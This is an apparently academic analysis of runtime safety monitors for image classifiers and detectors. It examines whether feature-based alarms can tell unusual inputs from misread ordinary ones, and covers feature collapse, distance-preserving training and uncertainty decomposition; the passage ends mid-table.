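How likely each cause is also depends on how common it is. The following figures are invented. A detector processes 10,000 images and misreads 5% of the ordinary ones. Its monitor raises an alarm on 60% of unusual images, 30% of misread ordinary ones and 3% of ordinary ones that the detector reads correctly. The table gives the number of alarms, and each group's share of them, for two proportions of unusual images:

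| Image | Alarm rate | Alarms if 2% of images are unusual | Alarms if 10% are unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual | 60% | 120 (22%) | 600 (61%) |
| Ordinary, misread | 30% | 147 (27%) | 135 (14%) |
| Ordinary, read correctly | 3% | 279 (51%) | 257 (26%) |

Both columns use the same detector and monitor. When 2% of images are unusual, an alarm is slightly more likely to come from a misread ordinary image than from an unusual one. When 10% are unusual, an alarm is more than four times as likely to come from an unusual image as from a misread ordinary one.

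The alarm provides some evidence. In the first column it raises the probability that an image is unusual from 2% to 22%. It also doubles the odds of an unusual image against a misread ordinary one (60/30 = 2), from 200:490 to 120:147 in the first column and from 1,000:450 to 600:135 in the second. The remaining differences between the columns come from the proportion of unusual images. An engineer has to learn that proportion from another source, and it may be what the team hoped to learn from the monitor.

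About half the alarms in the first column come from ordinary images that the detector read correctly. These alarms occur because the monitor's summary of normal features is too narrow. The score depends on that summary and on the threshold as well as on $x$ and $\theta$, so step 1 of the argument understates the number of possible explanations.

### Alarms without a change in the data

The stop-sign results of Cheng and colleagues provide measured support for the premise that different causes can set off the same alarm. They tested their activation-pattern monitor at four settings of the tolerance γ, on validation images that they expected to match the conditions of use. The smallest number of images that fits all their percentages is 240, which gives the counts in the last two columns:

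| γ | Images flagged | Errors among flagged images | Implied alarms | Implied errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% | 79 | 8 |
| 1 | 15.0% | 19.44% | 36 | 7 |
| 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% | 17 | 7 |
| 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% | 11 | 6 |

An alarm can therefore occur without any shift in the data, and even at the most tolerant setting, about half the alarms are on correct predictions. The images and the network are the same in every row. Loosening the monitor removed 68 of the 79 alarms but only two of the eight that flagged errors, so most of the alarms at γ = 0 came from the strictness of the rule.

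The evidence has limits. If there were only 11 alarms at γ = 3, a 95% confidence interval for the share of errors runs from about 28% to 79%. Some of the 11 may also have been rare images, such as a sign in deep shade, which can occur even in a set with no overall shift. The error rate also doesn't measure how many of the misclassified signs a person could have read.

Cheng and colleagues emphasize that when their monitor reports an unseen pattern, the report is always genuine. This means only that the pattern matches none of the stored ones. The report is equally genuine whether the pattern is new because the sign is strange, because the model read a normal sign poorly, or because the training set was small.

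They also suggest that developers treat frequent unseen patterns as a sign that the data have shifted. Frequent alarms are better evidence of the cause than a single alarm. As long as the weights stay fixed and the hardware works, the network processes any given image the same way each time. If the share of flagged images climbs from 4.58% to 15% and stays there, the mix of incoming images must have changed. The new mix could still contain nothing novel, just more of the ordinary signs that the network has always found difficult. A lasting rise in the alarm rate can therefore indicate a change in the inputs as a group, but it does not identify the cause of each individual alarm.

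### Reading more than a single score

A natural reply to the circle example is that a monitor should use the whole pattern of features. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025), a survey, is optimistic about methods that inspect activations, crediting them with "deeper insights into the causes of errors". Its example is an unexpected pattern in the hidden layers, but this is a symptom whose cause still has to be found. The survey also rates these methods above input and output monitors for all three problems it considers: errors on familiar data, errors on OOD data and adversarial attacks. This breadth is a good reason to use a feature monitor, but it makes an alarm harder to attribute, because any of the three problems could have triggered it.

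Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2023), in *A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection*, offer much stronger evidence for the optimistic view. They tested three object detectors and two classifiers with input faults (noise, blur or reduced contrast in the picture) and memory faults (single flipped bits in the memory that holds the weights or activations). They noticed that a harmful bit flip usually makes a few activations enormous, while a corrupted picture shifts many activations a little.

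Their monitor uses this difference. It adds up each feature map (the grid of values that one filter produces), then records the minimum, the maximum and every tenth percentile of these sums in each layer. It measures how far these values fall outside the range seen in fault-free runs, and a decision tree uses the results to classify the fault. With every convolutional layer included, it identified the fault category with more than 95% precision and 94% recall. Two to four of these values were usually enough. One had to come from the first half of the network, because an input fault disturbs the features from the first layer onward, whereas a memory fault disturbs nothing before the point where it occurs.

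This result shows that features can reveal the source of a fault, but it does not transfer easily to the runway problem. A flipped bit changes the network, so the undamaged network provides a standard for comparison. A detector that has learned to confuse taxiways with runways has the same weights on every image, including those that defined its normal range. Geissler and colleagues also counted a fault only if it changed the prediction, so every input fault in their results is a corrupted picture that the network also failed to handle. The monitor can't show whether a better network would have handled it.

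The test conditions were also favourable. The decision tree learned from labelled examples of the same kinds of fault it later had to recognize, and the data contained about two faulty runs for every fault-free one. Faults are much rarer in real use, which would lower the precision. The most common mistake was reporting noise where there was none, and for one classifier the precision for noise fell to 75.8%.

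### A separate detector for each cause

Another approach is to train a separate detector for each cause on the same features. One example is *FACER*, a 2020 paper that Gauerhof wrote with Christoph Schorn and reprints in *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving*. Its "feature activation consistency checker" sums each feature map and combines the sums from all layers into one list, which has 5,794 numbers for a network trained on CIFAR-100. A small second network uses this list to classify whether the main network is operating normally. Engineers can load different weights into the small network to detect noise, unseen classes or hardware faults. The 2020 experiments cover noise and unseen classes, and Schorn and others had tested bit flips in earlier work.

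The name of the detector that raised an alarm does not identify the cause. Each set of weights is trained only to distinguish one kind of anomaly from normal operation, so the noise detector may also raise an alarm when a new class appears.

The experiments with eight kinds of noise show the problem. A detector trained on Gaussian noise also recognized three other kinds that add fine speckle to a picture. When Schorn and Gauerhof trained a detector on seven kinds and tested it on the eighth, the AUROC on the CIFAR-100 network was 1.00 for each speckle-like kind, 0.97 for pixelation, 0.84 for blur, 0.81 for low contrast and 0.65 for excess brightness. Most detectors trained on blur or low contrast, which remove fine detail, had an AUROC near zero on speckle-like noise, so they rated the noisy pictures as more normal than the clean ones.

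A detector's ability to recognize disturbances it was not trained on is good for safety but makes diagnosis harder, because the detector will also raise an alarm for causes other than the one it is named after. An engineer can reduce the confusion by training a single classifier to choose among the causes, but that classifier will have to assign an unforeseen disturbance to one of the categories it was trained on.

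Stammler, Hoefer and colleagues (2023), in *EFFECT*, tried such a choice and compared it with plain anomaly detection on the same images. They recorded activations from an early and a late layer of two image classifiers, MobileNet and ShuffleNetV2. Their images came from four sources:

- ordinary ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly
- ImageNet-O, used as OOD data
- ImageNet-A, used to represent adversarial attacks
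- white noise, used to represent a hardware fault

The best method for separating normal from abnormal images was 93% accurate on ShuffleNetV2 and 90% on MobileNet. The best accuracy for identifying the source was lower, at 86% and 84%.

Some drop is inevitable because four options are harder than two, but the distribution of the mistakes matters more. The monitor was best at recognizing white noise, which is also the easiest source to distinguish by eye. Most of the confusion involved ImageNet-A, ImageNet-O and the ordinary photographs. ImageNet-A consists of natural photographs of known objects that classifiers tend to get wrong, so of the sources tested it is closest to the misread ordinary image in the argument. The test excluded the most relevant case, ordinary photographs that these two networks had misclassified, because the normal group included only correctly classified photographs.

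### How much a second reading adds

Li and colleagues use one score to detect OOD images and another to detect doubtful answers, but they measure only whether the system accepted or rejected each image. If the system rejects a familiar, misclassified image because of its OOD score, the result counts as a success even though the stated reason is wrong. The reported improvements in rejection therefore show little about whether the two scores correctly identify the cause.

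Two scores from the same network may also overlap in the information they carry. Shin and Kim studied what features add to softmax for catching errors. They removed the 512 directions in which the features vary most, then measured how far the remainder lay from training images. When they used this distance score alone, comparing each image with training images of its predicted class, rather than with the whole training set, raised the AUROC by 5.6 percentage points. When they combined the score with softmax, the gain shrank to about 0.2 points, because softmax already reflected most of the same information.

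The full method matched or improved on the AUROC of softmax in 379 of 385 combinations of network and shifted data, with the largest gains on natural changes such as unusual renderings of familiar objects. So the features contain evidence that the softmax score does not capture. But the method still combines everything into one number and is designed to predict errors, so its success does not show whether it can distinguish an ordinary image that the model misread from an unusual image.

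Bayes' rule shows what a richer reading would have to achieve. For an image with features $h$, the odds that it is unusual rather than ordinary and misread are

$$\frac{P(U \mid h)}{P(R \mid h)} = \frac{p(h \mid U)}{p(h \mid R)} \times \frac{P(U)}{P(R)}.$$

In the invented example, the first ratio on the right was 2 for the bare alarm. Suppose a richer reading finds a pattern that is 20 times as common among unusual images as among misread ordinary ones. If 2% of images are unusual, the odds that the image is unusual rather than a misread ordinary one are about 8 to 1, a probability of about 89%. If only 0.2% are unusual, the probability falls to about 44%. The pattern would identify the cause with certainty only if it never occurred in one of the two groups.

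Estimating that ratio also requires labelled examples of both groups. An engineer can collect foggy images and misread clear ones and compare their features, but cannot do this for a kind of unusual image that no one has thought of. Catching such images is a large part of a monitor's purpose.

### Whether input and model are separate causes

A more basic objection is that it makes little sense to ask whether the image or the network is responsible for an error, since every error involves both. Safety engineering has long treated failures this way. Gauerhof, following the automotive standard ISO 21448, describes dangerous events as the result of performance limitations combined with triggering conditions. If a detector misses a runway in fog, the fog is the triggering condition, the detector's weakness in fog is the performance limitation, and the error would not have occurred unless both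 were present.

The objection is right that the two causes are not exclusive. The runway in fog is both an unusual image and a misread one. The way to accommodate this is to ask two questions, whether the image was unusual and whether the network misread it. An alarm can accompany any combination of answers, and each calls for a different response:

| | Network read it correctly | Network misread it |
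|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | Loosen the monitor | Improve the training or the network |
| Unusual image | Consider extending the monitor's record of normal features | Add such images to the training data, or keep the system out of those conditions |

The argument is stronger if the input and the model can both be at fault, because the alarm then leaves four possibilities open instead of two. It still does not show whether the input is at fault or whether the model is.

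The weights do not change after training, so the score depends only on the picture. In that sense the picture causes every alarm, since it explains why its score differs from those of other pictures in the same network. But we could also put the same picture through other networks. If most of them process it normally, it is reasonable to look for the fault in this one. A feature monitor does not support this second comparison, because it only has a record of other pictures in its own network. Even the first comparison shows only that the picture is unusual in the way this network represents it. The flagged stop signs differed from the stored patterns too, although they came from a set with no known shift.

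### Letting the monitor use the image as well

The premise that the monitor has no other information is the easiest to remove, because an engineer can give the monitor the image as well. In the two-neuron example, any program that measures haze could then tell the foggy image from the clear one with the same features. Dario and colleagues similarly run a separate monitor on the image before the detector receives it.

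The argument applies in full only to monitors restricted to features and outputs, because the pixels can help show whether an image is unusual. They still don't show whether the network misread it. Geissler and colleagues point out that a blur detector may flag pictures that the network handles without difficulty. Confirming a misreading requires the correct answer, which a system in operation doesn't have. The absence of an alarm from an input monitor isn't conclusive either, because the monitor may have missed something unusual.

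Dario and colleagues are right that an alarm from such a monitor can't establish its cause with certainty. They also state that these anomalies cannot be "directly linked" to either unusual data or a misreading, which goes too far if it means that features contain no evidence about the cause. For known kinds of fault with distinct effects on the activations, a monitor can identify the source correctly most of the time. The evidence is weaker for naturally difficult images and weakest for conditions that nobody anticipated.

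After the stop-sign alarm, an engineer could justifiably log that the activation pattern was unlike those stored for the predicted class, and that about half of such alarms in validation accompanied an error. The alarm doesn't support recording the image as OOD. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* likewise objects to treating distance in feature space as proof that an input is OOD.

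## Unusual inputs that look ordinary in the model's features

Airports often mark a closed runway with a large cross. Suppose none of the runway detector's training images showed such a cross. A picture of a closed runway would then be unusual in a way that matters a great deal to a pilot. But the runway's edges converge as usual and its numbers are in the right place, so the detector may compute almost the same features as for an open runway. In that case, a feature monitor would raise no alarm, which would show only that the features resemble the stored ones.

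In the earlier example, the foggy picture and the misread one had the same features, so any score computed from those features was the same for both, and both set off the alarm. Pictures can also share features that don't set it off. If an ordinary picture $x$ and an unusual picture $x'$ have $h(x) = h(x')$, their scores are equal, so any threshold strict enough to reject $x'$ also rejects $x$. Later layers can't recover the difference between the pictures because each layer uses only the output of the one before it, but an earlier layer may still contain it.

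### What a classifier has no reason to keep

Training rewards a classifier for separating its classes. Suppose each input consists of two numbers, the first alone determines the class, and the second was always between 0 and 1 in training. A network that keeps only the first number classifies as well as one that keeps both, but it gives the inputs (1, 0.5) and (1, 100) the same feature, even though 100 is far outside the training range.

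*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* describes a ResNet-18 trained on three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy. When the model was given images of dogs, the Mahalanobis distance separated them from the training classes with an AUROC of 0.537, hardly better than chance. In a plot of the features, the dogs overlapped almost entirely with the cats. Fur and legs are enough to tell a cat from an airplane or a truck, and dogs have those too, so the training did not require features that distinguish cats from dogs.

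The overlap can occur even between inputs that don't look alike to people. When the researchers trained a smaller network only on automobiles and trucks, its confidence on dogs covered the same range as on trucks. A network computes its logits from its features, so output monitors also lack any information the features have lost.

Discarding information is often useful, however. A good detector should produce similar features for the same runway in bright and dull daylight. A monitor meant only to catch wrong predictions should arguably raise no alarm even on the closed runway, since the detector locates the runway correctly. But if the team wants to know when the scene has changed, the missing alarm is a failure. When a classifier is given a novel object, a missing alarm always lets an error through.

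### What the features still contain

The study also estimates how much of the difference remains in the features of networks trained on ImageNet. The researchers used two ResNets, two vision transformers, and three sets of OOD images: textures, plants and animals from the iNaturalist collection, and ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs of objects outside ImageNet's thousand classes. For each combination of network and image set, they trained a linear classifier, the "oracle", on the last-layer features of both ID and OOD images, then tested it on held-out images. A real monitor could not be trained this way, because nobody can supply examples of every unusual input beforehand. Even with this advantage, the oracle could not cleanly separate the harder OOD images from familiar ones. The researchers call its shortfall, 1 − AUROC, the irreducible error.

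Calling what a linear classifier misses "irreducible" is too strong, because a more flexible oracle might find it, and an earlier layer might contain more information. Suppose a network has one feature, with one familiar class at −1, an equally common one at +1 and all OOD images at 0. A linear classifier can only rank images in order along that feature, so its AUROC is 0.5, but the distance to the nearest class mean separates familiar images from OOD images perfectly. The linear oracle is still a demanding standard in practice, since the best of six common scores was consistently below it on ImageNet-OOD.

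A monitor can also miss an unusual image even when its features differ from those of ordinary images, because the difference may involve only a few features. The researchers pooled the ID and OOD features and found their principal components, the directions in which they vary most. They kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 components, whichever gave the Mahalanobis distance the highest AUROC. Using only these components raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average and, for the two transformers, closed almost the whole gap to the oracle.

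Surplus features make unusual images harder to detect because they add ordinary variation to the distance measure. Suppose the features of familiar images follow a Gaussian distribution in $d$ dimensions, and an unusual image is shifted by five standard deviations in one direction only. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a familiar image has mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2d}$, and the shift adds 25 to the mean. With 32 dimensions the standard deviation is 8, so the increase is about three standard deviations. With 768 dimensions the standard deviation is about 39, so the same increase is less than one standard deviation, and the AUROC falls from about 0.96 to about 0.67.

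The useful directions, however, depend on what the monitor has to detect. With one of the transformers, the 32 components chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved its detection but made the detection of textures and iNaturalist images significantly worse. Relative Mahalanobis and ViM, two refinements of the Mahalanobis distance, are designed to discount unhelpful directions using only in-distribution data, but on the transformers they brought negligible gains or did worse.

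### Larger models and examples of the unusual

More varied training leaves more information in the features, but the improvement is slow. The largest model in the study, ViT-G/14 DINOv2, was trained on internet-scale image data and still had more than 5% irreducible error on ImageNet-OOD. Ordinary scores do much worse than the oracle. At a threshold that accepts 95% of ImageNet photographs, the softmax score accepted 56% of the ImageNet-OOD photographs with this model and 77% with a standard ResNet-50.

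Some gains from scale should also count for less. Several of the best models in a wider comparison were pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that supplied the ImageNet-OOD photographs, so they had already seen the classes in the test images. Their AUROC rose sharply while their accuracy on ImageNet barely changed.

Outlier exposure addresses the problem more directly, by training the classifier to be uncertain about a set of foreign images. In the study, it improved a CIFAR-10 network's detection of most kinds of novel image, though not of handwritten digits. It also lowered accuracy by more than 10% on altered or differently sourced pictures of the familiar classes. Adding an "other" class has similar limits. The researchers trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It put bottles and cans in the "other" class but failed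 to do the same for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups.

### Missing familiarity rather than novelty

The familiarity hypothesis may explain how monitors detect novel objects even if features respond only to patterns that mattered in training. According to this hypothesis, monitors react mostly to the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones. Consistent with this, images of novel objects tend to activate fewer features strongly than images of familiar objects.

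An invented runway score shows the consequences. Let the logit be 4 if the picture has converging edges, plus 3 for a centre line and 3 for threshold markings, and let the alarm sound below 8:

| Picture | Edges | Centre line | Markings | Logit | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open runway | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 | no |
| Runway with a truck parked on it | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 | no |
| Open runway, markings worn away | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 | yes |

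The truck is the only new object in the three pictures, but it adds nothing to the score because no feature responds to it. The worn runway raises an alarm even though it shows nothing new.

*Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) starts from the hypothesis and argues that methods relying only on familiar features will consistently miss anomalies whose new features the pretrained network encodes poorly. It proposes that detectors should add features for what is new in the test input. The hypothesis fits scores based on logits best. A box or a Mahalanobis distance also responds to an unusually high feature or an unfamiliar combination of two familiar features, but neither can respond to a truck that leaves every feature unchanged.

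### Training that preserves distances

The main remedy for these failures is to train the network so that different inputs keep different features. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "feature collapse" for a network that maps in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs to the same point in feature space. In the paper's simplest example, two classes form two clouds of points in a plane. An ordinary network mapped the plane onto a line, and a point far from both clouds landed on top of one of the classes.

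To prevent this, they require the network to be approximately bi-Lipschitz. If $d(x,x')$ is the distance between two inputs, there must be positive constants $L_1$ and $L_2$ such that

$$L_1\,d(x,x') \;\le\; \lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert \;\le\; L_2\,d(x,x').$$

The lower bound rules out collapse. The upper bound stops a tiny change in the input from moving the features a long way.

The usual method comes from Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*. It uses residual blocks, which add their input to whatever they compute from it, so that a block's output is $x + g(x)$. Suppose $g$ never stretches a distance by more than a factor $\alpha < 1$. For two inputs a distance $D$ apart, $g$ can cancel at most $\alpha D$ of the difference between them, so the outputs are at least $(1-\alpha)D$ apart. After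 $m$ blocks, the bounds are

$$L_1 = (1-\alpha)^m, \qquad L_2 = (1+\alpha)^m.$$

Spectral normalization constrains $g$. After each training step, the program estimates the most that a layer's weights can stretch any vector, and scales the weights down if that estimate exceeds a chosen limit. The full method, SNGP, also replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training features.

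The experiments tested the two changes separately and together. The first two columns give the area under the precision-recall curve (higher is better) for telling CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 apart. The third gives the AUROC for recognizing requests that a chatbot's 150 services don't cover:

| Network | Trained on CIFAR-10 | Trained on CIFAR-100 | Chatbot requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.835 | 0.745 | 0.897 |
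| Spectral normalization only | 0.859 | 0.745 | 0.922 |
| Gaussian process only | 0.887 | 0.746 | 0.941 |
| Both (SNGP) | 0.905 | 0.801 | 0.969 |

On CIFAR-100, neither preserving distances in the hidden layers nor using an output layer that measures distance helped by itself. This makes sense because preserving distances does little if the output layer doesn't use them, and an output layer can't restore distances that the hidden layers have lost.

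van Amersfoort and colleagues reported a more dramatic improvement. For one method of telling CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers, the AUROC was 0.498 without the constraint and 0.959 with it. But the unconstrained version used a different architecture, VGG-19, which has no residual connections, so the constraint can't take all the credit. A standard residual network with plain softmax already reached 0.932, and their own method, DUE, reached 0.958.

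Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) showed in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* that the special output layer is unnecessary. They trained an ordinary classifier with residual connections and spectral normalization, then fitted one Gaussian per class to its features. This is close to the Mahalanobis monitor, except that each class has its own covariance. With a CIFAR-10 network, the method detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.979 and CIFAR-100 images with an AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.944 and 0.894 for a softmax score. Results on ImageNet were much weaker. The method reached 0.594 against ImageNet-O with a ResNet-50 and 0.632 with a wider network, while the softmax score was at chance. ImageNet-O is a hard test, but it covers the errors for which a monitor is most needed, because its creators selected photographs of unfamiliar objects that an ImageNet classifier had confidently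 placed in familiar classes.

### Why the guarantee is weaker than it looks

The lower bound shrinks quickly with depth. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and ten blocks, $L_1$ is about 0.001, so two inputs can end up a thousand times closer together without violating the bound. Engineers also loosen the limit on the weights to protect accuracy, and DUE used a limit of 3. A branch that can stretch distances threefold can also compute $g(x) = -x$, which cancels the input, so the proof no longer applies.

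Most image networks also reduce the number of dimensions. DUE turns a CIFAR-10 picture of 3,072 numbers into 640 features. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) proves that a map to fewer dimensions cannot be bi-Lipschitz. For example, any linear map from three dimensions to two sends some direction to zero. Convolutional networks lose information in layers that lower the resolution by discarding samples, which makes some fine patterns indistinguishable. Liu, Lin and colleagues note that a network can still approximately preserve distances after greatly reducing the number of dimensions. That is plausible for pictures like those in training, which occupy a small part of the space of all pictures, but an unusual picture may lie outside that part.

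It is also unclear which distance a network should preserve. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) points out that spectral normalization corresponds to the $L_2$ distance, which for images is based on the sum of squared pixel differences. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the cross on a closed runway covers 1% of the picture and changes each of those pixels by 0.5. The root-mean-square change is 0.05. Brightening every pixel by 0.1 gives a root-mean-square change of 0.1, twice as large. A network could preserve both distances perfectly and still place the closed runway closer to the training images than a harmlessly brightened picture. Liu, Lin and colleagues expect the two bounds together to favour meaningful distances, because the upper bound limits the effect of small pixel changes, but their proposition does not guarantee that the distances are meaningful.

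*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) reports that the constraint reduces collapse, mostly through the residual connections. The constraint improved OOD detection on simple tasks but not significantly on more complex ones. An alternative remedy is to require the network to reconstruct its input from the features, but this still let some features collapse completely if they didn't help separate the classes.

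*Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) lists the bi-Lipschitz condition as a goal, where distance means difference in meaning. It also recommends testing for collapse directly on chosen features. A runway team could paste crosses onto ordinary pictures and measure how far the detector's features move. This test takes little work and needs no theory of distance, but it covers only the changes that someone thinks to try.

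### What ordinary data can teach a monitor

Learnability theory studies when it is possible to learn OOD detection from ID examples alone. Fang and colleagues (2022) formalized the question and showed that the task can be impossible even under fairly strict assumptions. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) distinguished two meanings of "learnable" and thereby found more cases in which detection can be learned.

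In their setting, a learner draws examples from the ID distribution and knows which pairs of ID and OOD distributions are possible, but never sees an OOD example. In operation, a share $\alpha$ of inputs is OOD, and a rule $r$ that accepts or rejects inputs has the risk

$$R(r) = (1-\alpha)\,R_{in}(r) + \alpha\,R_{out}(r),$$

where $R_{in}$ is the rate of false alarms on ID inputs and $R_{out}$ the rate of missed OOD inputs. Detection is uniformly learnable if some fixed number of examples is enough, with high probability, to come within a chosen margin of the lowest possible risk, whichever pair is the true one. It is non-uniformly learnable if the number needed may depend on the true pair. The results depend on where ID and OOD inputs can occur:

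| Assumption | Non-uniformly learnable | Uniformly learnable |
|---|---|---|
| ID and OOD regions don't overlap | no | no |
| The gap between them is wider than $\tau$ | yes | yes, if the ID region has a bounded diameter |
| No overlap, and the ID or the OOD density is smooth (Hölder continuous) | yes | yes, if the ID region has a bounded diameter |
| No overlap, and the ID region is convex | no, in two or more dimensions | no |
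| The same, and the ID distribution has a density | yes | no, even with a bounded diameter |

The result in the first row disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. Keeping the two regions apart isn't enough, because any finite set of examples fits infinitely many ID regions, and a point close to an example may belong to some of them but not others.

This problem can be solved if every OOD input is known to be more than $\tau$ away from every ID input. A nearest-neighbour monitor with threshold $\tau$ then accepts all points within $\tau$ of a training example and rejects the rest. It never misses an OOD input, and its false alarms become rarer as examples fill the ID region. However, the number of examples needed to fill the region can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

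For a feature monitor, the gap must exist between the features. Pictures of open and closed runways may be well separated as pixels, but if the network gives them the same features, the gap is zero and the guarantee is lost. Garov and Chaudhuri consider separation plausible in the features of a suitably trained network, and name ImageNet and ImageNet-O as a benchmark with this kind of geometric separation. Mukhoti and colleagues obtained AUROCs of 0.594 and 0.632 on this pair. These results show that a gap there would be hard to exploit, but they don't rule one out, since a different score might do better. Engineers also can't measure $\tau$ from their training images, because it depends on inputs they haven't collected.

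## Splitting uncertainty into a data part and a model part

Research on uncertainty in machine learning divides the uncertainty of a prediction into an aleatoric part, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and an epistemic part, which comes from limited knowledge of the right model. These two parts appear to give an engineer separate numbers for judging whether the image or the network caused an alarm.

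*Unified uncertainty calibration* (Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz, 2023) illustrates the difference with a classifier of cows and camels. If a picture shows one of these animals but is too blurry to tell which, the aleatoric part should rise. If it shows a screwdriver, the epistemic part should rise, because the training data contained nothing like it. More training pictures would not make the blurry animal clearer, but they could teach the classifier about screwdrivers.

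Despite their names, the data part and the model part don't show whether the input or the model is at fault. The screwdriver is an unusual input, yet its uncertainty belongs to the model part. So does the uncertainty about an ordinary camel in a pose that was too rare in training for the classifier to learn. Even a perfectly measured model part would therefore be high in both of the cases that the engineer wants to tell apart. The data part is high for ambiguous images, which may be quite ordinary.

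The split could still narrow down the causes of an alarm if engineers could measure it reliably.

### The entropy formula

A single network gives one set of probabilities, which doesn't measure uncertainty about whether it is the right network. Engineers therefore compare the predictions of several networks. A deep ensemble is a group of networks with the same architecture, each trained from different random starting weights. The Laplace approximation takes less compute because it trains only one network, then draws alternative weights from a Gaussian distribution around the trained ones.

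Entropy measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability. In bits, the entropy of a prediction $p$ is $H(p) = -\sum_c p(c)\log_2 p(c)$, which is 0 for a certain answer and 1 for an even split between two classes. If $p_1, \dots, p_M$ are the predictions of the $M$ members and $\bar p$ is their average, then

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{data part}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m\sum_c p_m(c)\log_2\frac{p_m(c)}{\bar p(c)}}_{\text{model part}}.$$

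The data part is the expected entropy, meaning the average doubt within each member. The model part is the mutual information between the label and the choice of member, and it measures how far the members disagree. Three invented images show how the formula works for an ensemble of two cat-dog classifiers:

| Image | Predictions (cat, dog) | Total | Data part | Model part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
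| Clear photograph of a cat | (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Silhouette that could be either | (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Airplane | (0.99, 0.01) and (0.99, 0.01) | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

For the clear cat, the average prediction is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each member's prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, and disagreement between members accounts for the remaining 0.53. The silhouette has the same total, but all of it falls in the data part because every member gives both answers a probability of 0.5. So far the formula does what it should, although it assigns 0.47 bits to the data part for a photograph with nothing wrong with it.

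*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* points out that a cat-dog classifier may confidently misclassify an airplane that happens to have features it uses to tell cats from dogs. If both members of the ensemble make that mistake, the formula gives the same three values as for a cat that both classify correctly, or for a dog that both mistake for a cat. The shared mistake shows up in neither the data part nor the model part, so the airplane causes no alarm. Networks with the same architecture and training images can easily make the same confident mistake.

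### Familiar images with more than one right answer

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* distinguishes uncertainty about which label is right from uncertainty about whether an image comes from the training distribution. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so more than one label is valid. The researchers identified these photographs from human annotations and computed common uncertainty scores for them with five networks. The scores were much higher than for other in-distribution photographs. They separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6, so a high score was weak evidence of which group an image belonged to.

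The opposite mistake was also common. Striped patterns from a collection of textures were OOD for these networks, but scores based on logits separated them from ImageNet photographs no better than chance. Across 14 models and several OOD datasets, such scores averaged an FPR95 above 60%, so they missed most OOD images.

These scores mix data uncertainty and model uncertainty, and separating the two should help. A photograph with several valid labels should have high data uncertainty, and a photograph of an unfamiliar object should have high model uncertainty. A monitor could then raise an alarm only when model uncertainty is high.

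The study argues that this would fail even with a perfect measurement. As the number of ID training images grows without limit, the range of plausible models narrows to one, and the model part falls to zero. Unfamiliar objects still exist, but the model part can no longer detect them. To illustrate this, the researchers trained a new final layer on ResNet-18 features to recognize airplanes, dogs and trucks, with a Laplace approximation for the layer's weights. With more training data, the range of plausible weights narrowed and OOD detection worsened, approaching that of a single network.

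### Uncertainty that more of the same data can't remove

The argument assumes that enough ID data would settle what the model should predict everywhere, even far from the training images. Young (2026) constructs a counterexample in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. Inputs come from two regions, but all the training data come from region A, where the labels are coin flips. In region B, either 90% of labels are 1 or 90% are 0, and both rules are equally likely beforehand. Data from region A contain no information about which rule holds, so the true model part for a question about region B stays at 0.53 bits no matter how much region A data the model gets. A handful of labels from region B would remove most of that uncertainty.

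The clear cat in the table has the same values. An ensemble would measure this uncertainty correctly if half its members predicted (0.9, 0.1) and half (0.1, 0.9). Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on many simulated cases, some following each rule. The networks' disagreement within each ensemble fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits at the end, because every network learned the same even split, which is the best single answer when the rule is unknown. The whole bit of uncertainty was therefore counted in the data part, as with the silhouette, although more than half of it came from not knowing the rule.

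An ordinary deep ensemble learns from one dataset instead of many simulated ones, so this collapse need not occur, but disagreement among its members may mislead for a different reason. Young proves that in linear models with more weights than training examples, the variance of the ensemble's predictions grows with the square of the spread of the starting weights. Doubling that spread therefore quadruples the apparent model uncertainty, even though the data are the same. Young places practical ensembles between these two extremes.

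### How closely the two parts move together

If the formula separates two sources of uncertainty, some images should have a high data part and a low model part, and others the reverse. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested this on ImageNet with twelve methods that produce a range of predictions, including deep ensembles and Laplace approximations. It measured the rank correlation between the two parts, which is 1 if both rank the images identically and 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

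| Comparison | Rank correlation |
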